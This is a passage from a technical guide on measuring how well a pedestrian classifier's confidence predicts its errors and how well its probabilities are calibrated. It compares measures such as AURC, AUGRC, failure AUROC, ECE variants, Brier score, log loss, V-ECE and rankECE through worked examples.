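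Neither rate is much use without the other. A classifier that gives every crop a confidence of 0.51 has a remaining error rate of 0, as good as A's, but its remaining accuracy rate is also 0. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a system as very safe but very ineffective. They suggest setting a maximum for the remaining error rate and a minimum for the remaining accuracy rate. They think this may be feasible because, in experiments on German traffic signs, some methods kept the remaining error rate below 0.1% with a remaining accuracy rate above 80%. However, they consider even this short of what a safety-critical system needs.

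The same problem affects other summary figures. Williams and colleagues measured the share of pixels that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and recorded each method's best score across all certainty thresholds. On images from Scotland, one method scored 0.649, ahead of an ensemble of five networks at 0.634. But that method reached its best score at a threshold where 0.0% of pixels were both right and certain. Most of its labels were wrong, so it scored well by rejecting practically every pixel. The ensemble's best score came with 17.5% of pixels right and certain. Williams and colleagues therefore report that share next to every score.

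The remaining error rate is also easy to confuse with the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a robot processes 10,000 images and accepts 1,000 predictions, of which 10 are wrong. The remaining error rate is 0.1% (10 of 10,000), but the error rate among accepted predictions is 1% (10 of 1,000). A fleet operator can use the remaining error rate to estimate how many confident errors to expect from a given number of images. The error rate among accepted predictions indicates how far the planner should rely on a prediction it has just received.

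### Risk at every level of coverage

All these figures depend on the cut. To see the effect of every possible cut, the evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. At each step, coverage is the share of predictions accepted so far, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives a more general definition, in which each error can have its own loss:

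selective risk = (average loss, counting rejected inputs as zero) / coverage

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. A's curve stays at 0 until coverage reaches 96%, because all its right answers come first, and then rises to 4% at full coverage. B's curve starts at 100%, because its 40 most confident answers are all wrong, and falls as coverage expands to include right answers. If a robot rejects the 40 least confident answers, A has no errors left. B still has 40 errors in 960 answers (4.2%), slightly worse than the 4% with no rejections.

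The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is about 0.0008 for A and 0.169 for B. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls AURC the most common measure that takes every cut into account, but argues that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. These errors weigh more because selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is tiny at the start of the curve. In a test of 1,000 predictions, an error in the most confident prediction adds 0.0075 to the AURC, while an error in the 500th most confident adds 0.0007.

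Their alternative is to divide by the total number of inputs at every step. The result, which they call generalised risk, equals the remaining error rate if every error counts equally. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, is therefore the average remaining error rate over all levels of coverage. It is 0.0008 for A and 0.0392 for B. An error in first place now adds 0.0010 and an error in 500th place adds 0.0005, so an error's weight falls steadily with its position.

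Traub and colleagues object that giving extra weight to confident errors, which may sound desirable in a safety test, can make a measure get worse when the classifier gets better at ranking its errors. For example, two classifiers might each make eight predictions and get two wrong. When the predictions are ranked from most to least confident, the first classifier's errors are in second and eighth place, and the second classifier's are in fourth and fifth.

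| | Errors in 2nd and 8th place | Errors in 4th and 5th place |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.230 | 0.190 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.141 |

The first classifier ranks its answers slightly better and has the lower AUGRC, but the second has the lower AURC. Which classifier is safer depends on how many answers the robot accepts. If it accepts only the two most confident answers, it would act on one error with the first classifier and none with the second. If it accepts the top five, it would act on one error with the first and two with the second. Traub and colleagues designed the AUGRC for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a confidence threshold. If a robot's coverage is already known, the evaluator should report the risk at that coverage, since neither the AURC nor the AUGRC can replace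 it.

The choice of measure affects published comparisons. When Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets.

### AUROC for failure prediction

Another common summary, the AUROC for failure prediction, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that some confidence threshold separates all the errors from all the correct predictions, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A scores 1 because all its errors have lower confidence than its correct predictions, and B scores 0 because the order is reversed.

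This measure differs from the ordinary AUROC, which compares the scores of pedestrian crops with those of background crops. A has an ordinary AUROC of 0.998 and B has one of 0.878. B's figure looks reasonable because most pedestrians still score above most of the background, but it doesn't show that B is most confident when it is wrong.

The failure AUROC ignores the number of errors, so it can be misleading when classifiers differ in accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors in 1,000 predictions, all with higher confidence than any of its correct predictions. Its AUROC is 0. A second classifier makes the same ten confident errors and another 90 with very low confidence. Its AUROC is 0.9, because 90 of its 100 errors rank below every correct prediction. The second classifier scores far higher even though it makes just as many confident errors and ten times as many errors overall.

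The AUGRC avoids this by combining ranking with accuracy. If every error counts equally and e is the share of predictions that are wrong,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e × (1 − e) + e² / 2

The first term covers errors ranked above correct answers, and the second covers errors the robot accepts as it approaches full coverage, which even a perfect ranking can't avoid. The classifier with ten errors has an AUGRC of 0.010 and the one with 100 errors has 0.014, so the more accurate classifier now scores better.

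A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer accepted errors, even when two scores are applied to the same network. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scores that predict when a region in a labelled street scene is entirely wrong, meaning that it overlaps no true region of the same class. In one comparison, a score called MetaSeg had a higher AUROC than a simpler predictor (0.8420 versus 0.8375). But keeping the best-ranked 90% of regions in each image left a slightly higher failure rate with MetaSeg (24.71% versus 24.46%). This may be partly because the AUROC pooled regions from all images, whereas the failure rate weighted each image equally. Pooling can therefore hide poor performance on certain images as well as on certain classes.

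### Checking confident errors by hand

Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the test labels. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian as background and the classifier correctly reports "pedestrian" at 0.99, the prediction counts as a confident error. Label mistakes are likely to make up a larger share of a classifier's apparent confident errors as the classifier improves.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured missing labels in four widely used datasets. They asked annotators to mark every visible object again, and at least 11 people judged the class of each one. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, 40% in COCO (everyday photographs), 9% in Pascal VOC (another general collection) and 5% in Cityscapes (street scenes).

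The researchers then ranked a detector's false positives by confidence and checked how many pointed to a mistake in the original labels. They chose the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 for finding such mistakes.

| Dataset | Share of flagged detections that were label errors | Share of all label errors found |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| COCO | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 37.1% | 54.3% |
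| Cityscapes | 28.1% | 43.8% |

Without the ranking, only about 0.4% to 2% of the false positives were label errors, so label errors are heavily concentrated among the detector's most confident false positives. Ranking by confidence also found label errors better than three methods designed for the purpose.

The KITTI figures should be interpreted with some care because the new annotations include areas that the original annotators deliberately marked "don't care", and many of the added objects are small or hard to identify. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 0.8, the number of missing objects fell from 22,710 to 961.

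Missing objects are mainly a problem for detectors. A classifier given ready-made crops is more exposed to wrong class labels, which are rarer. Expert reviewers estimated that between 1.4% and 3.9% of the original labels in the four datasets had the wrong class, with margins of error of one to three percentage points. Even this is enough to distort a count of rare errors. If 2% of the 1,000 labels used to test A and B were wrong, a classifier that was confidently right on those 20 crops would appear to have made 20 confident errors. With such labels, it would be impossible to verify that a classifier met a requirement to keep the remaining error rate below 0.1%.

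An evaluator should therefore look at every confident error. For B's 40 images, this takes a few hours at most. Reviewers should not see the original label or the classifier's answer, because people tend to agree with a suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but they found no such effect in KITTI. It's also sensible to use several reviewers and to record ambiguous images separately, because marking each one "right" or "wrong" would hide the disagreement.

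Checking only the apparent errors also biases the count. It can remove errors but never add any, because a crop counts as correct when the label and the classifier make the same mistake. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the confident answers counted as correct, and the evaluator should report the counts before and after the corrections.

### Which scores predict failures best

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones based on the classifier's own outputs. It also cites a medical imaging benchmark in which no score was best under every change in conditions.

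Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that many of the alternatives add little because they measure how far an image's features lie from those of each class, and the network's last layer has already used the same information to calculate its probabilities. This fits the result in *ShiftGuard*, where adding distance from the class centre made error detection worse. Shin and Kim also argue that top probability misses some changes in an image's features, because features can change in directions that have almost no effect on the confidence. Their method removes the main directions of variation from the features and measures the distance between what is left and the nearest training examples of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the top probability, using a weight chosen on validation data.

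Results also depend heavily on where the robot operates, so an evaluator can't assume that the best score in one city will be the best in another. Williams and colleagues trained networks on labelled images from Cityscapes and measured how well various scores detected misclassified pixels in images from other places. In London, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.723 and the entropy of a five-network ensemble only 0.630. On KITTI the order reversed, with 0.785 for softmax and 0.845 for the ensemble. Their own method did best in both places, at 0.895 and 0.888, but it had the advantage of training on unlabelled images from the new locations.

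The evidence is stronger for predictors that use a network's internal features. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studied VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, on difficult pairs of images. The failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident quarter of the pairs to 6% in the most confident, but within each quarter, VGGT's confidence was close to useless for telling failures from successes. A probe, which is a small model trained on VGGT's internal features, could still tell them apart within each quarter, and it beat VGGT's own confidence in every category of image but one. VGGT isn't a classifier, so the result may not apply to classifiers, although ConvNeXt-base's softmax confidence also missed some of the information in its raw scores.

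How good a new score looks also depends on the baseline. Kang and colleagues found that MetaSeg left fewer failures than entropy in all 12 of their comparisons, but they could not show that it was better than ranking regions directly by their predicted probability of failure. Entropy was a weak baseline here because it was computed from the failure prediction itself. It is low when failure is almost certain, so ranking by entropy keeps regions that are almost sure to be wrong.

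Better calibration does not necessarily help either. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, point out that a perfectly calibrated vision-language model's accuracy above any confidence threshold equals its average confidence above that threshold. If its accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.95, then 5% of them are wrong. They propose adjusting confidences towards a target where accuracy exceeds the stated confidence when confidence is high and falls below it when confidence is low. They report that this separates right and wrong answers better in a range of experiments.

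Their theoretical comparison is less convincing than it appears, because it changes the accuracy at each confidence level while keeping the number of predictions at each level fixed. If most predictions have a confidence above 0.5, the new target would require a higher overall accuracy, which adjusting confidences can't achieve without changing the predicted labels. Any real gain has to come from changing how the predictions rank by confidence. The method can do this because it adjusts each image's confidence separately, using the image's features as well as the raw scores. The resulting confidences are deliberately uncalibrated, so a robot that used them as probabilities would incorrectly weigh the risk of a collision against that of an unnecessary stop.

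## Measuring calibration

A robot that uses a classifier's confidences as probabilities, for instance by adding up log-odds from several cameras, needs them to be accurate, whereas a robot that only compares each confidence with a threshold needs it to fall on the correct side. Calibration measures test this accuracy by comparing stated confidence with how often the classifier is correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 such measures. Most evaluators use only a handful, and even these rank classifiers differently.

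### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, an evaluator:

1. records the confidence of each test prediction and whether it was right
2. divides the confidence scale into bins, usually 10, 15 or 20 of equal width
3. calculates the average confidence and the accuracy of the predictions in each bin
4. plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and adds the diagonal where the two are equal.

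Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. With ten bins, A has two points. The point for its 960 correct predictions is slightly above the diagonal, with a confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 1. The point for its 40 wrong predictions is far below the diagonal, with a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0. B has one point, because all 1,000 of its predictions have a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.942 and their accuracy is 0.96, so the point is almost on the diagonal.

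Many published diagrams use bars, which can hide the gap. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) gives an example where the bar for the bin from 0 to 0.1 has a height of 0.08, but the average prediction in that bin is 0.02, so the classifier is off by 0.06. The bar would look the same if the average prediction were 0.08 and the classifier were perfectly calibrated. Placing each point at the bin's average confidence, as Lane advises, avoids this problem. The evaluator should also show the number of predictions in each bin, because a bin with five predictions can be far from the diagonal by chance.

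### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. This is the "top-label" version, which considers only the class that the classifier chose. With ten bins, the results are:

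- A: 0.96 × |1 − 0.94| + 0.04 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.082
- B: 1 × |0.96 − 0.942| = 0.018

By this measure, B looks more than four times better than A, although B makes all its errors at 0.99 confidence. Using 15 bins changes nothing, because the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and still contains all of B's predictions. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.95 separates B's errors from its correct answers, so B's ECE rises to 0.96 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 0.097, while A's stays at 0.082.

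B scores well with wide bins because ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before comparing them. B's right answers are each underconfident by 0.06 and its errors are each overconfident by 0.99, so in a shared bin the two largely cancel out. Finer bins prevent this by separating the two groups, but ECE still weights each bin by its share of the predictions. Even with 20 bins, B's 40 errors add only 0.040 to the total, less than the 0.058 from its 960 slightly cautious right answers. A single error at 0.99 would add 0.001. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises ECE because a wildly incorrect prediction may have little effect on it.

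Researchers have proposed many variants to deal with these problems. The table applies some of them to A and B.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 or 15 equal-width bins | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| ECE, 20 equal-width bins | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| ECE, 10 equal-mass bins | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Maximum calibration error, 10 equal-width bins | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Maximum calibration error, 20 equal-width bins | 0.60 | 0.99 |
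| Class-wise ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.034 | −0.018 |

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, here 100. B's errors then share a bin with only 60 correct predictions, and that bin has an average confidence of 0.96 but an accuracy of 0.60. Ten equal-mass bins are therefore enough to rank A ahead of B.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Lane suggests it may suit safety-critical applications best, since it describes the worst case, but warns that it is very sensitive to where the bins fall when the test set is small. B's result jumps from 0.018 to 0.99 when the number of bins doubles. One wrong answer with 0.7 confidence, if alone in its bin, would produce a maximum calibration error of at least 0.7, however good the classifier was elsewhere.

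Class-wise ECE measures the calibration error for each class separately, then averages over all classes. For the pedestrian class, the evaluator bins every crop by its pedestrian probability, whatever its label, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of crops that really show a pedestrian. B's class-wise ECE is twice its top-label ECE because B is miscalibrated in opposite directions for the two labels. When B predicts "pedestrian", its average confidence is 0.945 and it is right 90% of the time, compared with 0.941 and 97.5% when it predicts "background". Top-label ECE pools the two groups, so the overconfidence in one partly cancels the underconfidence in the other.

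With three or more classes, top-label ECE also does not measure how the classifier divides the remaining probability. Suppose a traffic-light classifier gives each image in a set 0.80 for green, 0.19 for yellow and 0.01 for red. If 80% of the lights are green and the other 20% are red, top-label ECE is 0, even though the classifier has underestimated the chance of a red light by a factor of 20. The class-wise gaps are 0 for green and 0.19 for each of the other two colours. Full multiclass calibration is even stricter. It requires every class to occur at its predicted rate among images given the same set of probabilities. Testing this with bins is impractical because most combinations of probabilities would have few or no predictions.

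### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous in a robot. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) propose a miscalibration score that keeps the sign of each gap:

MCS = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

A positive score means overconfidence. The similar "expected signed calibration error" subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive score there means underconfidence. Evaluators should state which convention they use.

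On ImageNet, nine of the 13 networks that Ao and colleagues tested were underconfident on a class-weighted version of this score, despite deep networks' reputation for overconfidence. But the signed score can hide confident errors. Without the absolute values, the bins no longer matter, and the sum is the average confidence minus the overall accuracy. This gives −0.034 for A and −0.018 for B, so the classifier with 40 near-certain errors counts as slightly underconfident.

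Adding up the positive and negative gaps separately is more informative. With 20 bins, both classifiers have an underconfidence of 0.058, which comes from their right answers, but B has more overconfidence from its wrong answers (0.040, compared with 0.024 for A).

Ao and colleagues also calculate scores for each class, but they group the images by true class, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a classifier gives 100 crops a pedestrian probability of 0.8 and 80 of them show a pedestrian, it is perfectly calibrated on those crops. Grouping by true class puts the 80 correct answers in the pedestrian group, where the classifier looks underconfident, and the 20 wrong answers in the background group, where it looks extremely overconfident. Weighting the gaps between confidence and accuracy by group size gives an error of 0.32. This may help explain why one vision transformer in their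 tests had an overall ECE of 2.2% but a class-weighted ECE of 13.4%. Grouping by predicted class avoids the problem.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they score each prediction separately and then take the average. For a two-class problem, let pᵢ be the pedestrian probability for crop i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the crop shows a pedestrian and 0 if not:

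- Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(probability given to the true class of crop i)

Lower values are better for both the Brier score and log loss. Each of A's right answers adds (1 − 0.94)² = 0.0036 to the Brier sum and each of its errors adds 0.60² = 0.36, which gives a Brier score of 0.018. B's errors add 0.98 each, and its score is 0.043. On log loss, A scores 0.096 and B scores 0.244. Both measures rank A ahead of B, and neither requires choosing a number of bins. The original Brier score adds up the squared differences for both classes, which doubles these values, so evaluators should say which version they used.

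Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true probability of a pedestrian is q and the classifier reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.160 and reporting 0.99 gives 0.196. The corresponding expected log losses are 0.50 and 0.93. The average absolute difference between p and y isn't proper. For the same q, its expected value is 0.32 for a report of 0.8 and only 0.20 for a report of 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

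A proper score combines two things, which the formula above already shows for a single prediction. If C is the true share of pedestrians among crops with the same stated probability p, the Brier score on a very large test set is

average of (p − C)² + average of C(1 − C)

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the calibration error. The second measures how poorly the scores separate the classes. It is 0 when every group of crops with the same score contains only one class, and largest when every group is an even mix. Log loss splits in the same way, with different formulas for the two parts. An older version of the split writes the second part as "uncertainty", which depends only on how common each class is, minus "resolution", which depends on the classifier.

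The split can be misleading on real test data. When almost every prediction has a different probability, each group contains a single crop, so C is always 0 or 1. The second part is then zero and the whole score counts as calibration error, as Lane points out. If an evaluator uses bins to avoid this, the split again depends on the number of bins. With ten bins, only 0.001 of B's Brier score of 0.043 counts as calibration error, and most of the rest counts as poor separation. With 20 bins, all 0.043 counts as calibration error. The total score doesn't change, so it is safer to rely on the total than on the split.

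### Near-certain errors, clipping and wrong labels

A single prediction can add at most 1 to the Brier sum, whereas log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log loss, one at 0.999 adds 6.9, and one at 0.999999 adds 13.8. Each extra nine adds another 2.3, and a wrong answer at exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite, however many other answers were right.

This makes log loss the more sensitive measure of extreme errors, but also a fragile one. Software often prevents infinite values by clipping, which keeps every probability at least a small distance from 0 and 1. The result then depends on that distance. A completely certain wrong answer has a loss of 16.1 if the distance is one in 10 million, and 34.5 if it is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). In a test of 1,000 crops, that one answer would add 0.016 or 0.035 to the log loss, compared with A's total of 0.096.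 Evaluators should report the distance, use the same one for every classifier, and count how many predictions were clipped.

Mislabelled images have the same effect on log loss as near-certain errors. If 2% of the 1,000 test labels were wrong, a classifier that is right about every crop with a confidence of 0.9999 would have a log loss of 0.184. If the same number of wrong labels fell on A's right answers, A would score 0.151 and rank above the perfect classifier, despite making 40 real mistakes. An evaluator should therefore correct the labels before comparing totals.

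Sumler and colleagues propose the entropic calibration difference, a signed measure based on log loss that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. It is the actual log loss minus the log loss expected if the classifier's probabilities were correct. A's expected log loss is 0.245, so its score is 0.096 − 0.245 = −0.149, which indicates underconfidence. B's score is 0.244 − 0.220 = +0.023, which indicates overconfidence.

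The sign is right for both classifiers, but the size of B's score is misleading. Sumler and colleagues suggest treating scores near 0 as generally "safe". B scores much nearer to 0 than A because its many cautious right answers offset its confident errors. A classifier that gave every crop a probability of 0.5 would also score 0. If such offsetting matters, Sumler and colleagues recommend looking at results for separate ranges of confidence.

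### Bias from bins and sample size

A measured ECE differs from the true calibration error for two reasons. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out, which makes the ECE too low, as with B. Chance also pushes it too high, because accuracy in a small bin rarely equals the average confidence exactly, and taking the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive error.

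Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the second effect for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal-width bins and n predictions, the expected value of the squared version of binned ECE is about K/(6n), although the true error is 0. For 1,000 predictions, this is equivalent to a typical gap of 4 percentage points with ten bins and 13 points with 100 bins. Finer bins would catch B's errors but also make good classifiers look worse. A larger test set reduces the bias, so ECE values from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

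Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error, however many test examples it uses. The true accuracy could swing up and down between neighbouring confidence values too quickly for a finite sample to reveal. Every practical method therefore assumes that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

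Several methods reduce the bias:

- **Choosing the number of bins from the data.** One proposed rule makes the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size. Kängsepp and colleagues use cross-validation instead: they fit diagrams with different numbers of bins on part of the test data and keep the number that best predicts the labels in the rest. In an example with 3,000 predictions, they arrived at 14 bins.
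- **Equal-mass bins.** These have lower bias than equal-width bins, according to work that Lane reviews. The drawback is that bins become wide where predictions are scarce, which may be just where the errors are.
- **Debiasing.** For each bin, the evaluator estimates how large the squared gap would be through chance alone and subtracts it. This corrects the upward bias but can't recover errors that have cancelled out.
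- **Kernel estimates.** These replace the bins with a moving average that gives more weight to predictions with similar confidence. The evaluator still has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Cumulative measures avoid the choice. The evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus confidence, divided by N. For a calibrated classifier, the total stays near 0. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error is the total's largest distance from 0. A's total drops to −0.024 over its 40 errors and then climbs to 0.034. B's total climbs to 0.058 over its right answers and then falls to 0.018. The calibration errors are 0.034 for A and 0.058 for B. Lane notes that having no arbitrary settings is an advantage when a measure is used to show regulatory compliance.

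### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

A simple way to test whether chance explains a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is to simulate a calibrated classifier. The evaluator keeps the confidences, randomly marks each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculates the ECE, then repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance is unlikely to explain it.

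An existing test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error to check calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, the error divided by the expected random variation should exceed about 2.24 only 5% of the time. This ratio is 4.2 for A and 7.8 for B, so both are clearly miscalibrated.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that a classifier is calibrated, because a small test set may not reveal miscalibration. Failing one may not matter much either, because no real classifier is perfectly calibrated and the test will always detect some miscalibration if the test set is large enough. Lane describes experiments on large datasets in which the miscalibration was statistically beyond doubt but small. An evaluator should report the size of the calibration error as well as the test result.

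### Two estimators from 2026

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by measuring how much correcting the classifier's probabilities would help. The method splits the test data into five parts and trains a small model, called a recalibration function, on four of them to predict the true probability from the classifier's stated one. It checks the result on the fifth part, then repeats the process until each part has been used for checking.

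The method estimates the average absolute error using only whether the recalibration function would raise or lower each confidence. Each prediction contributes the outcome minus the confidence if the function would raise the confidence, and the confidence minus the outcome if it would lower it. For B, a good recalibration function would raise 0.94 and lower 0.99. The right answers then contribute 0.06 each and the errors 0.99 each, so the average is 0.097, the same as with 20 bins.

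The accuracy of the estimate depends on the recalibration function. One that raised all of B's confidences would give 0.96 × 0.06 − 0.04 × 0.99 = 0.018, the same result as using ten bins. Temperature scaling, a common correction with a single setting, can only raise or lower all the confidences together. On B it would lower them, and the estimate would be −0.018, which the method reports as 0. The standard version of V-ECE therefore starts with temperature scaling and adds a more flexible correction based on decision trees.

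V-ECE is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error, because it checks the recalibration function on data that was not used to fit it. Binned ECE has no such guarantee. Berta and colleagues tested both on predictions from 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and check on the same data, including binned ECE, were too high in 69% to 98% of tests, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with more, but only 37% and 30% of the squared error.

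With two classes, Berta and colleagues found that V-ECE estimated the squared error significantly more accurately than every binned estimator, including a debiased one. For the absolute error, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. With three or more classes, they did not test binned estimators, but V-ECE was far more accurate than the only existing alternative, a kernel estimate. All the tests used tabular data rather than images, and most of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated. The direction of V-ECE's bias matters for safety because a high value is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may only mean that the recalibration function failed to capture it.

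The method proposed by Chatterjee and Barber, called rankECE, needs neither bins nor a second model. It works for two-class problems and estimates the squared error. The evaluator sorts the test crops by pedestrian probability, calculates each residual (y − p), multiplies each residual by the next one in the list, adds up the products and divides by n:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same stated probability. If the classifier is calibrated there, their residuals average zero, and so does the product of the two. If the true probability is 0.1 lower than stated, both residuals average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error.

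The formula assumes that no two crops have the same score. If the scores in A and B differed very slightly within each group, rankECE would be 0.017 for A and 0.041 for B, close to the true squared errors of 0.018 and 0.043. With ten bins, the squared version of ECE for B's pedestrian probabilities is only 0.001. RankECE does well here because B's errors are adjacent in the sorted list, whereas bins mix them with correct answers. Scattered confident errors would be harder to detect, because a wrong answer between two correct ones contributes two negative products and lowers the total.

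Like V-ECE, rankECE does not exceed the true error on average. In tests on four language models that judged whether product reviews were positive, rankECE was closer than binned ECE to the best available estimate of the true error. Binned ECE with ten bins worked well for two of the models but not the other two, and an evaluator would not have known in advance which. Neither new estimator has the track record of ECE, and the tests of rankECE did not include image classifiers.

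For small test sets, Lane recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score alongside binned or kernel measures, because it is stable and can't be lower than the root-mean-square calibration error. Together with rankECE, it gives a rough range for that error. For B, the range is 0.201 (the square root of rankECE) to 0.207. The range would usually be much wider for a real classifier, because the Brier score also includes error from poor separation.

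### When annotators disagree

All these measures assume that each image has one correct label. When annotators disagree about a blurred figure at the edge of a road, a majority vote usually decides the label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, by Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), shows that majority voting can make an overconfident classifier look well calibrated.

Suppose 70% of annotators say "pedestrian" for each of 100 distant figures. The majority label is then "pedestrian" for all 100. Against these labels, a classifier that predicts "pedestrian" with 0.99 confidence appears almost perfectly calibrated, and one that predicts it with 0.70 confidence appears underconfident by 0.30. If the evaluator instead compares each prediction with a randomly chosen annotator's label, the classifier at 0.70 is perfectly calibrated and the one at 0.99 is overconfident by 0.29.

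Tao and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with three clusters of points, one of which had a 70–30 split in its labels. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased ECE against labels drawn from the full distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%.

They also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. One network agreed with the original labels 97.3% of the time. Measured against randomly drawn annotators, its ECE was 4.97% before temperature scaling and 4.29% after scaling with majority labels. Scaling with one randomly chosen annotation per image reduced it to about 1.5%. A test set therefore needs several annotations per image to measure this miscalibration, but correcting it may take only one per image, as long as that one is an individual annotator's label and not the majority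 label.

Whether the annotators' split is the right target depends on the task. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as uncertainty that nobody can remove, which makes sense if a surface is on the border between mud and firm ground. But a figure by the road either is a pedestrian or isn't, and if 30% of annotators answer "background", that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that nobody is there. For such objects, a later frame taken closer up or a reading from another sensor would provide a better label. If neither is available, the evaluator can report calibration separately for images on which annotators agreed and those on which they didn't.

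### Which measures to report

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If 20% of test crops showed pedestrians, a classifier that gave every crop a pedestrian probability of 0.2 would have an ECE of 0 but miss every pedestrian. Calibration can also improve while the ability to separate right from wrong answers gets worse. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) reports that a training method called label smoothing reduced a network's ECE on a 100-class photograph dataset from 19.1% to 5.8%, but also reduced its AUROC for failure prediction from 85.2% to 81.5%.

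Proper scores cover both properties, but they can still be better for a classifier that makes more confident errors. Suppose a third classifier labels all 1,000 crops with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 990 right. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.010 and its log loss is 0.056, all better than A's. Yet a robot that accepts any answer above 0.9 would act on ten wrong labels from this classifier and none from A. Those ten errors are consistent with perfect calibration, because one in 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.99 should be wrong.

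An evaluator should therefore report at least:

- a reliability diagram for each predicted class, with the number of predictions in each bin
- ECE with equal-mass bins, for more than one number of bins, with overconfidence and underconfidence shown separately and the value that a calibrated classifier would get by chance
- the Brier score and log loss, with the version of the Brier score and the clipping limit
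- the confident-error rate and the coverage at the cut that the robot will use.

If ECE changes sharply with the number of bins, as it does for B, the evaluator should look at the individual predictions in the affected bins. V-ECE or rankECE can provide a second estimate, especially when a binned result is surprisingly low.

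## Weighting errors by cost and severity

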